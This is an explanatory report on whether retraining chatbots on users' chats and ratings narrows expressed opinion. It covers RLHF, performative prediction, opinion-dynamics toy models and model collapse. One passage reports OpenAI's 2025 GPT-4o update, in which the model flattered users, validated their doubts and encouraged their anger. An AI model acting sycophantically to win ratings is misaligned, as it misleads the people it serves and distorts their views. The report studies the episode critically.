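# Repeated retraining on feedback shaped by the model: does it narrow the opinions people express?

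## What is the feedback loop, and what does it mean for expressed opinion to narrow?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on large language models, programs that produce text after training on enormous amounts of writing. Part of that training uses people's reactions to the models' own answers. Once a company has released a model, the people who supply the writing and reactions are often its users, who read its answers, draft letters with it and rate its replies. In a retraining round, a company deploys a model, collects some of its users' text and ratings, and trains a successor on them.

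Many rounds of retraining could shrink the range of opinions people express. If a model leans slightly towards some views, its users' writing and ratings may shift the same way, and the next model may learn from them and lean further. Whether this happens is partly a mathematical question about where repeated retraining ends up and partly an empirical question about people. An expressed opinion is what a person conveys in writing, speech or ratings, which may differ from what they privately think. Expressed opinion narrows when the spread or number of expressed opinions across a population falls, whether or not the average changes.

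### One question, one round

Suppose a city's residents are arguing about whether to ban cars from the centre, and many of them ask a chatbot about it.

Anthropic, the developer of Claude, describes two broad stages in its notice on model training. During pretraining, the model learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text. That text contains both the shopkeeper's case against a ban and the cyclist's case for one, so a pretrained model can continue a passage arguing either side. Post-training then shapes which answer the model gives by default.

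Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a central method of post-training. *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback* (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, 2023) describes how it works. People compare pairs of answers and choose the one they prefer. The developer uses these comparisons to train a reward model, a separate model that predicts which answer people will prefer. Then the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely.

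In the usual version, the reward model gives each answer a single number, r, and the predicted probability that a rater picks answer A over answer B is 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). If 70 of 100 raters prefer an answer proposing rush-hour restrictions to one proposing a full ban, the fitted gap in reward is ln(70/30), about 0.85. The gap would be the same if all 100 raters had the same mild preference and each picked the restrictions seven times in ten. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, object that the single score used in current practice discards information about whether people disagreed.

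The deployed model tends to recommend rush-hour restrictions. One resident reads the answer and closes the window. Another asks the model for a letter to the council and posts it on a neighbourhood forum. A third presses the thumbs-up button. The developer already has the chats and the thumbs-up, and its web crawler may find the forum post. Its engineers add some of this material to the training data for the next version, which will answer later residents who ask about cars.

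### Four links, and the evidence for each

This cycle can sustain itself only if the model affects what people express, the developer collects that expression, training incorporates it into a new version, and that version's responses carry it back to users.

Two quantities indicate how strongly the steps of the loop are linked. Feedback strength, b, is the weight of the deployed model's output in people's next responses. If b is zero, retraining fits the model to opinions it has not influenced. The synthetic share, s, is the fraction of a round's training data that earlier models produced or shaped.

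The collection of users' chats is the best-documented part of the loop. In *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, King, Klyman and colleagues (2025) read the privacy policies that Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI had in May 2025, and concluded that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. That August, Anthropic announced in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) that it would let users of its consumer plans choose whether their chats were used for training, and would keep the chats of those who agreed for five years. In September 2026, *How to stop AI companies from training on your data* (James, 2026) still listed ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Copilot, Grok and Meta AI among the tools that collect conversations to improve their responses.

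Companies' data rules affect whose opinions enter training. According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, the company trains ChatGPT further on people's conversations unless they opt out, and it excludes business customers by default. But if someone who has opted out rates a reply, OpenAI may train on the entire conversation around it. Similarly, under Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice*, users who have turned off activity saving but submit feedback also send Google up to 24 hours of recent chats. So among people who have opted out, only those who give feedback contribute anything, and there is no reason to expect their views to be typical.

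The developer can also get text from outside its chat logs. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* lists public forums, blogs and posts among the company's sources, which would cover the resident's letter to the council.

Evidence on absorption improved in 2026 because the European Union now makes developers publish summaries of their training data. The European Commission's *General FAQ* explains that the summary template requires developers to disclose whether they trained on user interactions. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026), for Claude Opus 5, confirms that the company did, using chats that users allow it to use and conversations they report through the thumbs and feedback buttons. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), for the Gemini 3 Pro family, lists user chats with Gemini Apps as training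 data.

OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) says the company did not train the model on interactions with the model itself, but did use interactions with its other services, such as ChatGPT and its coding tool Codex. Excluding GPT-6 Astra's own interactions probably breaks less of the feedback loop than it seems to. The model reached the European market the day after the summary's date, so it had hardly any public users to learn from, whereas past ChatGPT conversations were with its predecessors. OpenAI also used GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 to generate synthetic training data, so output from older models enters training even without user interactions.

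None of these three summaries gives the amount of user data, or any figure from which an outsider could work out s. In *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), AIAL, an Irish research group that grades the summaries, gave the whole set mostly a C for transparency and between C- and D for usefulness. It also criticized phrases like "may use" that leave open whether a company did the thing at all.

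*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), a paper on Meta's chatbot, describes how user ratings can be used in training. The researchers trained a reward model on a million examples, each consisting of a conversation, a reply, and a record of whether the user had pressed a "Love" reaction. They had to oversample the loved replies to bring them up to 10% of the data, so the signal comes from a small minority of exchanges. They then trained the chatbot against this reward model and two others, one for helpfulness and one for safety, which both dilute the influence of the Love reactions.

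The other source is OpenAI's account of an April 2025 update that made GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, markedly sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged their anger, and OpenAI began withdrawing the update within days. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believed that this and other changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. Some expert testers had thought the model felt slightly off, but the small group of users who tried it before launch liked it, so OpenAI launched it. OpenAI's earlier, shorter explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

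This episode combines collection, absorption and return in a single product used by hundreds of millions of people. But the diagnosis is the developer's own, and the update changed several things at once, so outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed. The episode is also weak evidence for narrowing in particular, because a sycophantic model tells both opponents and supporters of a car ban that they are right, which might leave the spread of opinion unchanged or even widen it.

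Retrained models almost certainly return to users, since companies retrain them in order to release them, but the speed varies. Cursor, which makes a coding assistant, uses live user interactions to train its Composer model and produces a new version every five hours. That loop is very fast, but it concerns code. OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o affair mentions five major updates to the model in about a year.

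The remaining link is the first, the model's effect on what people express. The developers' documents on training data contain no evidence about it, and much of the theory assumes some value of b. Because it is a claim about human behaviour, testing it requires experiments on people. For the loop to work, all four links must also hold for the same material. Much preference data comes from hired reviewers, who may never have discussed car bans with a chatbot, and much user data concerns code or recipes. Each link could therefore be real while very little opinion passes through all four.

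### Measuring spread among 100 people

Suppose 100 residents place themselves on a five-point scale, from 1 (strongly against the ban) to 5 (strongly for it). At the start, 30 are strongly against, 30 against, 20 undecided, 15 for and 5 strongly for. The average is 2.35.

Variance is the average squared distance from that average, and it measures how far apart people's views are. Here it is 1.43. Entropy measures how many views people hold and how evenly they divide among them, regardless of how far apart the views are. The formula is H = −Σ pᵢ log₂ pᵢ, where pᵢ is the share of people holding view i. The starting group has an entropy of 2.13 bits, about the same as 4.4 equally popular views would give. The third measure is the share of people holding the rarest of the five views, which is 5%.

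| What happens | People at 1 / 2 / 3 / 4 / 5 | Average | Variance | Entropy (bits) | Rarest view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 30 / 30 / 20 / 15 / 5 | 2.35 | 1.43 | 2.13 | 5% |
| Opinion flips | 5 / 15 / 20 / 30 / 30 | 3.65 | 1.43 | 2.13 | 5% |
| Opinion bunches up | 10 / 50 / 35 / 5 / 0 | 2.35 | 0.53 | 1.58 | 0% |
| Two camps form | 60 / 0 / 0 / 0 / 40 | 2.60 | 3.84 | 0.97 | 0% |
| The five keenest soften | 30 / 30 / 20 / 20 / 0 | 2.30 | 1.21 | 1.97 | 0% |
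| Supporters stop speaking | 30 / 30 / 20 / 0 / 0 | 1.88 | 0.61 | 1.56 | 0% |

When opinion flips, the city goes from opposing the ban to favouring it, but every measure of spread stays the same. A model that caused this would have enormous political influence without narrowing opinion. When opinion bunches up, variance falls by more than half and the strongest supporters disappear, but the average does not move, so a study that tracked only the average would show no effect.

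The measures can also disagree. If everyone moves into one of two opposing camps, variance nearly triples while entropy falls by more than half, so whether opinion has "narrowed" depends on whether one cares about the distance between views or the number of views that remain. The broader measures barely change when a rare view disappears. If the five strongest supporters soften by one step, nobody expresses their original position any more, but entropy drops by only 8%. This is a reason to count rare views separately, especially since models trained on generated text tend to lose rare content first.

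### Persuasion, silence and rewording

In the last row of the table, unlike the others, nobody has changed their mind. The 20 supporters have stopped taking part, perhaps because the chatbot's answers made their position seem eccentric, so the statistics cover only the 80 people who still speak. The variance and entropy are close to those for bunched-up opinion, where all 100 people still take part. Researchers could easily spot the missing 20 with a list of residents, but a web crawl provides no such list, so they can't tell from the text whether supporters stopped speaking or never existed.

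Persuasion is the more familiar route. Residents read the case for rush-hour restrictions, find it convincing and say so, and what they express matches what they think. The tool can also narrow expressed opinion by rewording it. Suppose a resident who wants every car gone by spring asks for help with a letter, and the draft calls for "a phased and balanced approach". She sends it because it reads well. Her view has not changed and she has not stayed silent, but the text that the council reads, and that a crawler may collect, is milder than her view.

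A researcher can distinguish persuasion, silence and rewording by asking the same people for their views in private, without the tool, before and after expressed opinion narrows. Persuasion changes the private answers. Silence leaves them unchanged but reduces the number of people who speak in public, and rewording makes the public text differ from the private answer. In all three cases, the next version of the model trains on the public text. The distinction matters to anyone trying to reverse the narrowing, because the old range of opinion still exists after silence or rewording and a private survey can find it, but after persuasion it may be gone.

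This scheme assumes that people have a private opinion to compare with, and often they don't. Ghafouri and colleagues point to a long line of survey research, starting with the political scientist Philip Converse in 1964, in which people gave nearly unrelated answers to the same political question months apart. Many had no settled view and answered anyway. The same seems to happen when people rate AI output. In tests on two existing datasets of human feedback, Ghafouri and colleagues found that removing the least consistent raters reversed the majority verdict on whether content was harmful for 18.6% of prompts. If a resident has never thought about car bans, the chatbot's draft may be the first opinion she has ever expressed on them, and the choice between calling that persuasion and calling it rewording is somewhat arbitrary. To find out whether the opinion has become her own, someone would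 have to ask her again later, but a chat rating is normally given only once, about one reply.

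## Does repeated retraining settle down, and does that narrow what people say?

Each version of a model changes what people write and rate, so the next version has different data to fit. These changes could continue indefinitely, or they could shrink each round until a new version is practically the same as the last. Theorists have worked out fairly precisely when the changes shrink. But their results are mostly about the model, and a model can settle down while its users' opinions are still becoming more alike.

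### Models that change their own data

Performative prediction is the study of models whose deployment changes the data that developers later use to train and judge them. The survey *Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces this concern to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that a published economic forecast would alter the economy and so invalidate itself. In the 1950s, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that at least one forecast can still come true after publication if the outcome changes continuously with the forecast.

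Suppose a newspaper forecasts the share of residents who will vote for the car ban. If a forecast of 0% leads to some support, and a forecast of 100% leads to less than full support, then some forecast in between must match the result it produces. This proves that a self-consistent forecast exists, but it doesn't give a method for finding one.

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2021; first presented in 2020) turned this into a theory of retraining. Its main tool is the distribution map D(θ), which gives the distribution of data that people generate once a model θ is in use. For a chatbot, D(θ) would describe all the letters, forum posts and ratings that the city produces while θ is the current version. The developer doesn't know the map and sees its output only for deployed models.

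Retraining then becomes a simple procedure, which Perdomo and colleagues call repeated risk minimisation. The developer collects data from D(θₜ), finds the model with the lowest average loss (a numerical penalty for errors) on those data, deploys it, and starts again:

θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average loss on data from D(θₜ).

A stable point is a model that repeated retraining leaves unchanged. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken stable points to echo chambers, because the data that a stable model induces never give a reason to change it. A different model might still have a lower loss on the data it would induce. The model with the lowest such loss is called performatively optimal, and it is usually not the stable one.

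Perdomo and colleagues illustrate the difference with a biased coin, and their formulas also apply to the city. Suppose a model uses whether a resident cycles or drives to predict whether she supports the ban. Without the model's influence, 70% of cyclists and 30% of drivers would support it. But people drift towards what the model predicts for their group. For every percentage point that the prediction for cyclists is above 50%, their actual support rises by 0.2 points.

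The first model predicts that 70% of cyclists will support the ban, and 74% do. The retrained model predicts 74%, and support rises to 74.8%. Further retraining brings the prediction closer to 75%, the stable point, where prediction and outcome agree. The performatively optimal model overstates support, predicting 83% when the resulting figure is 77%. But its prediction also makes cyclists more alike and therefore easier to predict, so its average squared error is slightly lower than at the stable point (0.183 against 0.188).

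Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call these two ways of lowering the loss learning and steering. Learning fits the model to people as they are, while steering changes people so that the model can predict them better. A developer who knew the map and cared only about loss would have a reason to make each group more uniform. Plain retraining doesn't optimize for this, but in this example it still makes each group somewhat more uniform. If the city has as many drivers as cyclists, overall support stays at 50% throughout, so a citywide survey would not show the change.

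### When retraining converges

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges under a condition on three quantities.

Sensitivity, ε, is the most the data can change when the model changes by one unit. The paper measures the difference between two sets of data by the earth mover's distance, the least amount of shifting that would turn one into the other. For the 100 residents, this is the average number of steps each would have to move along the five-point scale.

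Strong convexity, γ, measures how steeply the loss curves upwards around the best model. The best model is well defined when the curve is steep, but when it is nearly flat, many models fit almost equally well and a small change in the data can move the best one a long way.

Smoothness, written here as L, limits how much the slope of the loss can change when a data point or the model changes a little. When L is low, small shifts in what people say can change that slope only slightly.

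By the theorem, if ε < γ/L, retraining converges to a single stable point from any starting model. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to that point by at most εL/γ. If that ratio is 0.5, less than 0.1% of the distance remains after ten rounds. When the model predicts a single number and the loss is the squared error, γ and L are both 2, so the condition becomes ε < 1. This means that moving the model by one point must move people by less than one point, so that each round's disturbance is smaller than the one before.

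Perdomo and colleagues show that retraining can fail to converge if any one of these conditions is dropped. In one of their examples, the loss is linear instead of bowl-shaped, so the best model is always at one end of the permitted range. Using the model at either end produces data for which the other end is best, so retraining jumps between −1 and 1 forever, however weakly people respond to the model.

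In another example, no stable point exists. In the city's case, suppose the model forecasts support for the ban as a number between 0 and 1. If the forecast is one half or more, supporters assume they have won and none of them turn out, so the outcome is 0. If the forecast is lower, they all turn out and the outcome is 1. Every forecast is therefore wrong, and retraining makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1 forever. The 1950s argument does not apply because the outcome jumps at one half instead of changing continuously.

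That example looks less alarming if the developer keeps old data. In *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction*, Farina and Perdomo (2026) retrain on all the data collected so far instead of only the latest round. The forecasts then begin 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5, 1/2, 3/7 and approach 1/2, the performatively optimal forecast.

Farina and Perdomo prove a much more general result that needs no assumption about how people respond. It covers training methods whose average loss catches up with that of the best fixed model in hindsight. If a developer uses such a method and picks at random among all the versions it has produced, the mixture is approximately stable, and it becomes more stable with more rounds. They see this as a reason why common training methods don't cause runaway loops. This is a strong result about models, but the supporters in the example never stop switching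 between staying at home and turning out, even though the forecast barely moves. Farina and Perdomo also cite earlier work showing that the stable solution can have the highest loss of all.

The original theorem probably does not cover chatbots. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) applies it to repeated rounds of RLHF, with the reward model in the role of θ. A small change to a reward model can greatly change which answers score best, so sensitivity generally lacks the fixed limit that the theorem needs to guarantee convergence. Retraining may well converge even without that limit.

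Retraining converges more easily when some of the data come from outside the loop. *Partially Performative Prediction* (Lee and Zrnic, 2026) studies the case where only part of the training data responds to the deployed model. If that part is the synthetic share, s, the condition for convergence becomes ε < γ/(sL). When half the data don't respond to the model, people can react twice as strongly before the guarantee fails. The outside data may also change over time, which moves the stable point that retraining converges toward.

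### What survives strong feedback

The 2020 theorem covers weak feedback, but a widely used chatbot's influence on some questions might be strong. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, assumes that people's responses always contain a part that does not depend on the model, called the stable signal. In Hardt's example, a platform predicts how long visitors will watch a video. Watch time depends partly on the video's quality, which is the signal, and partly on the prediction, because the platform displays videos more prominently when it predicts long watch times.

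If the average response is a times the signal plus b times the model's prediction, and the developer minimises squared error, then

next model = a × signal + b × current model.

Suppose people's responses give weight a = 0.4 to a signal of 1 and weight b = 0.6 to the current model, which starts at 0. The next versions of the model are at 0.4, 0.64 and 0.784, and the sequence tends to 1. Each round removes 40% of the remaining gap, even though the model has more weight than the signal, because the signal is added again every round while the model only carries forward what earlier rounds produced.

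With b = 1.1 the echo grows. The same start gives 0.4, 0.84, 1.324 and 1.856, and the numbers increase without limit. Hardt's remedy is regularisation, an added penalty on large predictions. Developers normally use it to stop a model from fitting noise, but here it damps the feedback. A penalty of strength δ divides the right-hand side of the recursion by 1 + δ, so retraining converges whenever b is positive and less than 1 + δ. For a = 0.4, b = 1.1 and a signal of 1, the results are:

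| Penalty δ | Gap remaining after each round | Where the model ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 110% | grows without limit |
| 0.2 | 92% | 4.00 |
| 0.5 | 73% | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 55% | 0.44 |

All three penalties restore convergence, but to very different values. The signal is 1 in every row, and the model matches it only when the penalty is 0.5. Retraining recovers the signal's direction but not its size. If residents' own support were 1 for rush-hour restrictions and 0.5 for a full ban, the last row's penalty would give 0.44 and 0.22. The model would rank the two proposals correctly and get their ratio right, but it would show less than half of residents' actual support for each.

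Even without a penalty, the model settles at the true signal's size only if a and b add up to 1, as they do in the first example. With a = 0.4 and b = 0.8, it would settle at 2, twice the true signal.

The result assumes that feedback is equally strong on every question, and the direction can change when it isn't. Hardt also works out the uneven case, where each question settles at its own level. Suppose the signal's contribution is 1 for rush-hour restrictions, with b = 0.2, and 0.8 for a full ban, with b = 0.6. Without a penalty, the model settles at 1 / (1 − 0.2) = 1.25 for the restrictions and 0.8 / (1 − 0.6) = 2 for the ban, which reverses their ranking. Uneven feedback seems likely for opinions, since someone who has argued about parking for years will probably rely on a chatbot less than someone who has never thought about it.

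Convergence can also be slow. Hardt's result holds for any nonzero signal share, but with a = 0.01 and b = 0.99, each round removes only 1% of the gap, so halving it takes 69 rounds. GPT-4o had about five major updates in a year. At that pace, 69 rounds would take almost 14 years, and the city would have decided about its cars long before then.

Hardt extends the argument to language models trained on mixtures of human and generated text. He also shows that, in the simple model, three consecutive versions are enough to calculate b. But the recursion describes only the average response to each question, which can stay the same while the range of opinions narrows.

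### Two cities with the same model

A toy model, made for this report, illustrates the consequence. Each resident has a private view on the five-point scale, but expresses (1 − b) times that view plus b times the model's view. The developer then sets the next model's view to the average of the expressed views. The example uses b = 0.2 and the 100 residents from before, whose views have an average of 2.35 and a variance of 1.43.

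In the first city, private views never change. A resident whose private view is 5 expresses 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 2.35 = 4.47, and a resident whose private view is 1 expresses 1.27. Everyone's distance from the average shrinks to 80% of what it was, so the variance, which depends on squared distances, falls to 64%. Residents start every round from the same private views and so express the same opinions, which keeps the variance at 64% however often the developer retrains.

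In the second city, the views people express in one round become their private views in the next. The first round looks the same as in the first city. But in the second round, the contraction applies to views that have already contracted, so the variance falls to 64% of 64%, or about 41% of its original value.

| Retraining rounds | Model's view, both cities | Variance left, fixed private views | Variance left, adopted views |
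|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.35 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 2.35 | 64% | 64% |
| 2 | 2.35 | 64% | 41% |
| 5 | 2.35 | 64% | 11% |
| 10 | 2.35 | 64% | 1% |

After ten rounds, everyone in the second city expresses a view between 2.2 and 2.6. The model stays at 2.35 in both cities in every round, so a developer who inspected only the model could not tell which city it was in. A model's convergence therefore does not, by itself, show how widely opinions are spread. Whether opinions narrow once or keep narrowing each round depends on whether people return to some view or experience outside the loop before they speak again.

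The anchor also determines whether a model's initial bias lasts. Suppose the first model is at 3 instead of 2.35. In both cities the average expressed view rises to 2.48 in the first round. In the first city, the residents' own views then pull it back to 2.38 and then 2.36. In the second city nothing pulls it back, so it stays at 2.48 permanently.

Even the one-off contraction could be hard to see in a survey. If the residents of the first city had to round their expressed views to whole numbers, 1.27 would become 1, 2.07 would become 2, and so on. The only visible change would be that the five strongest supporters moved from 5 to 4, so the measured variance would fall by 15% instead of 36%.

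### Where the theory puts the anchor

The convergence theorem relies on an unstated assumption about anchors. In *Dissecting Performative Prediction*, Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues (2026) point out that the basic framework has no memory, so people respond to every model as if it were the first one ever deployed. This is true of the first city but not the second, where people respond to a model at 2.35 differently in round ten than in round one. Without memory, the same model always produces the same data, so the spread of the data can't keep shrinking once the model stops moving. The theorem is therefore not evidence against compounding narrowing, because it assumes from the start that narrowing can't compound.

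*Performative Prediction in a Stateful World* (Brown, Hod and Kalemaj, 2020) adds memory by letting the population's response depend on its previous state as well as on the model. In one of the paper's examples, the new outcome is 1 plus ε times the old outcome plus ε times the model. Because the model is a copy of the old outcome, the old outcome counts twice, and retraining converges only if ε is below 1/2. Without memory, ε would only have to be below 1. Memory can therefore make it harder for the model to settle, as well as allowing opinion to contract repeatedly.

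The two cities resemble two much older models of how people influence one another. In Morris DeGroot's 1974 model, people repeatedly replace their opinions with a weighted average of the opinions around them. *Towards Consensus* (2022) notes that under weak conditions they end in perfect agreement. Noah Friedkin and Eugene Johnsen's 1990 model adds what *Opinion Dynamics* (2025) describes as a private, fixed innate opinion, alongside the public opinion each person expresses. Expressed opinions end up closer together than innate ones, but differences remain.

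*A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I* (2017) reports that experiments in small and medium-sized groups have validated the Friedkin–Johnsen model. This is some evidence for the first city, but only for people influencing other people. The experiments don't establish that the same anchors hold over years of drafting letters with a chatbot. The tutorial also allows the fixed opinion to come from the media or another outside source, in which case the anchor may not be independent of what people read.

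*How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) has the published model most similar to the second city. Each person receives one piece of private information about an unknown quantity at the start and none afterwards. People then average the beliefs of those around them with an AI's output, and the AI retrains on current beliefs. Everyone converges on a single belief, whatever weight below 1 they give the AI. People in the model would also reach full agreement without the AI, by listening to each other, so the AI affects only which belief they converge on. In the toy model, residents never talk to one another, so all of the narrowing comes from the chatbot.

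Acemoglu and colleagues compare the final consensus with the plain average of everyone's initial information. They divide the population into a majority and a minority who each listen mostly to their own group, and ask whether any weighting of the two groups in training brings the consensus closer to that average across a range of social networks and degrees of reliance on the AI. Some weightings do if the AI updates slowly enough. Above a certain speed, practically none do, because the AI learns beliefs already distorted by the majority listening mostly to itself, then feeds the distortion back. When the majority is twice the size of the minority, giving it more than 80% of the training weight moves the consensus further from the average at any level of segregation. For a factual question, this is a loss of accuracy. For the car ban, it would mean the city agrees on something that its residents'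 initial views, counted equally, did not support.

Real people are presumably somewhere between the two cities. Suppose, in the toy model, that each resident's new private view is one-tenth her original view and nine-tenths what she last expressed. With b still at 0.2, the narrowing compounds for a while and then stops, with about 8% of the original variance in expressed opinion left. If the original view has a weight of one half, 44% is left. Even a weak anchor to the original view therefore prevents complete convergence, though it leaves very little variety.

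Opinions stay varied only if something keeps drawing residents back to their original views. If residents instead change their minds slowly, moving a tenth of the way each round from their current private view to what they have just expressed, nothing draws them back. The variance then halves about every 17 rounds and approaches zero. A shopkeeper whose customers arrive by car has a reason to return to her old view every working day. Many questions people ask a chatbot have no such connection to their daily lives, and the second city may be the better guide to those.

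## When does training on text written with a model's help erase rare views?

A language model can learn a view only from texts that express it. The model in the two cities was a single number, so it had no rare views to lose. Suppose instead that the next chatbot trains on letters that residents drafted with the current one. If hardly any of those letters call for a full ban, the next chatbot has few examples of that view to learn from, even though no resident has changed her mind.

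Model collapse is the loss of rare content, and later of most variety, when developers train models over and over on generated data.

### The 2024 experiment

Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, distinguished early from late model collapse. Early on, a model loses the "tails", the improbable content of the original data. Later, its output bears little resemblance to the original data and usually varies much less.

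They traced this to three errors that build up over the rounds. The main one is finite sampling. A limited set of generated texts can leave out a rare view by chance, and the next model can't learn a view that is missing from its data. The second is limited model fit. A single bell curve fitted to data with two peaks puts most of its weight between them, so two opposing camps on the car ban would be modelled as mostly moderates. The third is imperfect training, since a learning procedure can be biased toward some solutions for reasons unrelated to the data.

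Shumailov and colleagues showed that if each generation copies a finite sample of the last, sampling alone eventually eliminates every view but one. The probability that a given view survives equals its original share, so a view that starts with a 5% share has a 5% chance of being the one that remains.

The language-model experiment started with OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, which the researchers trained further on Wikipedia text. They cut the text into blocks of 64 tokens (words or pieces of words) and had the model continue each block for another 64 tokens. These continuations became the next generation's training set, which was as large as the original. The researchers ran the whole sequence five times with different random seeds.

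The researchers measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts real text. A perplexity of 34 is equivalent to choosing among 34 equally likely tokens at every step. Training on the real articles lowered perplexity from 115 to 34. When later generations trained only on generated text, performance worsened, in the paper's ambiguous phrase, "from 20 to 28 perplexity points". Performance degraded only slightly when the researchers mixed in a random 10% of the original data each round and trained for twice as long.

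Given a prompt about the builders of medieval church towers, the first model produced muddled architectural history, and the ninth generation produced a list of jackrabbits with tails of different colours. Later generations mostly produced text to which the first model would have assigned a high probability, but also some that it would never have produced. Collapse therefore narrows the original content while adding new errors, and a simple count of distinct statements could miss the narrowing because it would include those errors.

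### Chance losses and sharpening

If 1% of a model's texts express a particular view, and the next training set is 100 of those texts drawn at random, the probability that none of them expresses the view is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 0.37. With 1,000 texts, it is about 0.00004.

Repeated training makes this somewhat worse, because the view's share rises and falls and can't recover once it reaches zero. After ten rounds, the probability that the view has disappeared is about 84% with 100 texts per round, about 18% with 1,000, and about one in 30 million with 10,000.

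*Rate of Model Collapse in Recursive Training* (Suresh, Thangaraj and Khandavally, 2024) found that the time to forget a word grows roughly in proportion to how often it occurred in the original corpus. In a corpus of a million texts, 10,000 express the 1% view, so chance alone would take something like 10,000 rounds to erase it, or about 2,000 years at the pace of GPT-4o's major updates.

A rare view's survival depends on how many texts express it, not on their share of the corpus. A shopkeeper's argument about deliveries on one street may appear in only three forum posts, and billions of other texts in the corpus don't protect it. *Drift and selection in LLM text ecosystems* (2026) likewise finds, in simple word-sequence models, that rare words and phrases disappear first. The fraction of text replaced each round determines how fast they disappear, but not the end result.

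Sharpening is a different mechanism. It depends on temperature, a setting that controls how strongly a model favours its most probable options. At temperature T, the generating program raises each option's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to 1. At T = 1, the output keeps the proportions that the model learned, and below 1 it exaggerates them.

Suppose the model has learned that 60% of texts favour rush-hour restrictions and 40% a full ban, a ratio of 1.5. At a temperature of 0.8, the ratio in its output is 1.5^1.25, or 1.66, which is a 62/38 split. The next model learns that split and widens the gap again. The split reaches about 78/22 after five rounds and 98/2 after ten.

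This calculation doesn't depend on the number of texts, so a bigger corpus doesn't help. A view expressed in 1% of texts falls to 0.3% after one round, 0.08% after two, 0.01% after three and less than one in a million after five. In a corpus of a million texts, chance would take thousands of rounds to reduce the view that far. At real data sizes, sharpening is therefore a much larger threat than chance, except to views that only a handful of texts express.

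The calculation treats a view as one choice between options. Real models apply the temperature to every token, and people can phrase a view in many ways, so the effect on opinions could be weaker or stronger than calculated. Other settings matter too. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (Xie and Hu, 2026) points out that restricting a model to its few most probable tokens also removes rare content from the text that the next model learns from.

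The 2024 experiment mixed the two mechanisms. Shumailov and colleagues generated their text by beam search, which looks for the most probable continuation instead of drawing one at random. We can't tell from their results how much of the loss came from chance and how much from this bias toward probable text.

### Keeping old data

The harshest assumption in that experiment was that each round's generated data replaced the earlier data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) argued in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?* that in practice new data accumulate alongside old. They trained sequences of small language models (9 to 125 million parameters) on short children's stories. When the stories generated by each model replaced the previous training data, the error on held-out stories rose with every round. The error stayed level or fell when they kept the original stories and added the new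 ones.

To test whether the larger size of accumulated datasets explained the result, Gerstgrasser and colleagues let a purely generated dataset grow at the same rate. Models trained on it still got worse, though more slowly.

They proved why in a simple linear model. With replacement, each round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. With accumulation, the error added in round i shrinks like 1/i², and the sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65. If the dataset grows but contains only generated data, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which has no upper limit.

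Researchers disagree about how far this settles the matter. *Position: Model Collapse Does Not Mean What You Think* (2025) argues that with accumulation the error probably stays bounded, even as the human share of the internet approaches zero. It also reports the opposing view that collapse generally persists unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero. The two positions are partly compatible, because an error that stops growing can still leave a model worse than one trained on human data alone.

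A bounded error is weak evidence that rare views survive, because the error is an average over all text and a view that appears in 1% of texts contributes little to it. Gerstgrasser and colleagues' own experiment with pictures of faces illustrates the problem. When generated pictures replaced the earlier training data, the models ended up producing practically one face. When generated pictures were added to the earlier data instead, the models preserved major differences such as gender but no longer seemed to generate glasses and accessories.

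Shi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at Model Collapse*, also worked with images and found that entropy fell sharply within about twenty rounds. They note that variance usually takes so many rounds to become negligible that its loss is rarely a practical concern. The generated images still covered much the same range, but they gathered in many tight clusters. If opinions behave in the same way, a model could go on producing the strongest cases for and against a car ban while losing most of the positions in between.

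### Adding fresh data

New human text can do something that old text can't, which is to keep correcting the model. Hardt derives how quickly it does so. Suppose that in each round a share s of the data is the latest model's output and the rest is fresh human text. With unlimited data and a perfect fit, the next model reproduces that mixture exactly, so

distance from the human distribution after t rounds = sᵗ × initial distance.

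After ten rounds, hardly any of the distance remains with s = 0.5, but 35% remains with s = 0.9. The fresh share may shrink over time, as long as the shares from all rounds add up to infinity. Shares of 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on meet this condition, but shares of 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on do not.

If the developer keeps all past data and adds the same amounts each round, the distance falls only polynomially, roughly as t^−(1−s), because the pool still contains earlier models' mistakes. When the starting pool is as large as each round's additions, 34% of the distance remains after ten rounds for s = 0.5, and 81% for s = 0.9. Keeping old data therefore protects a model that started out accurate, but slows the correction of an inaccurate one.

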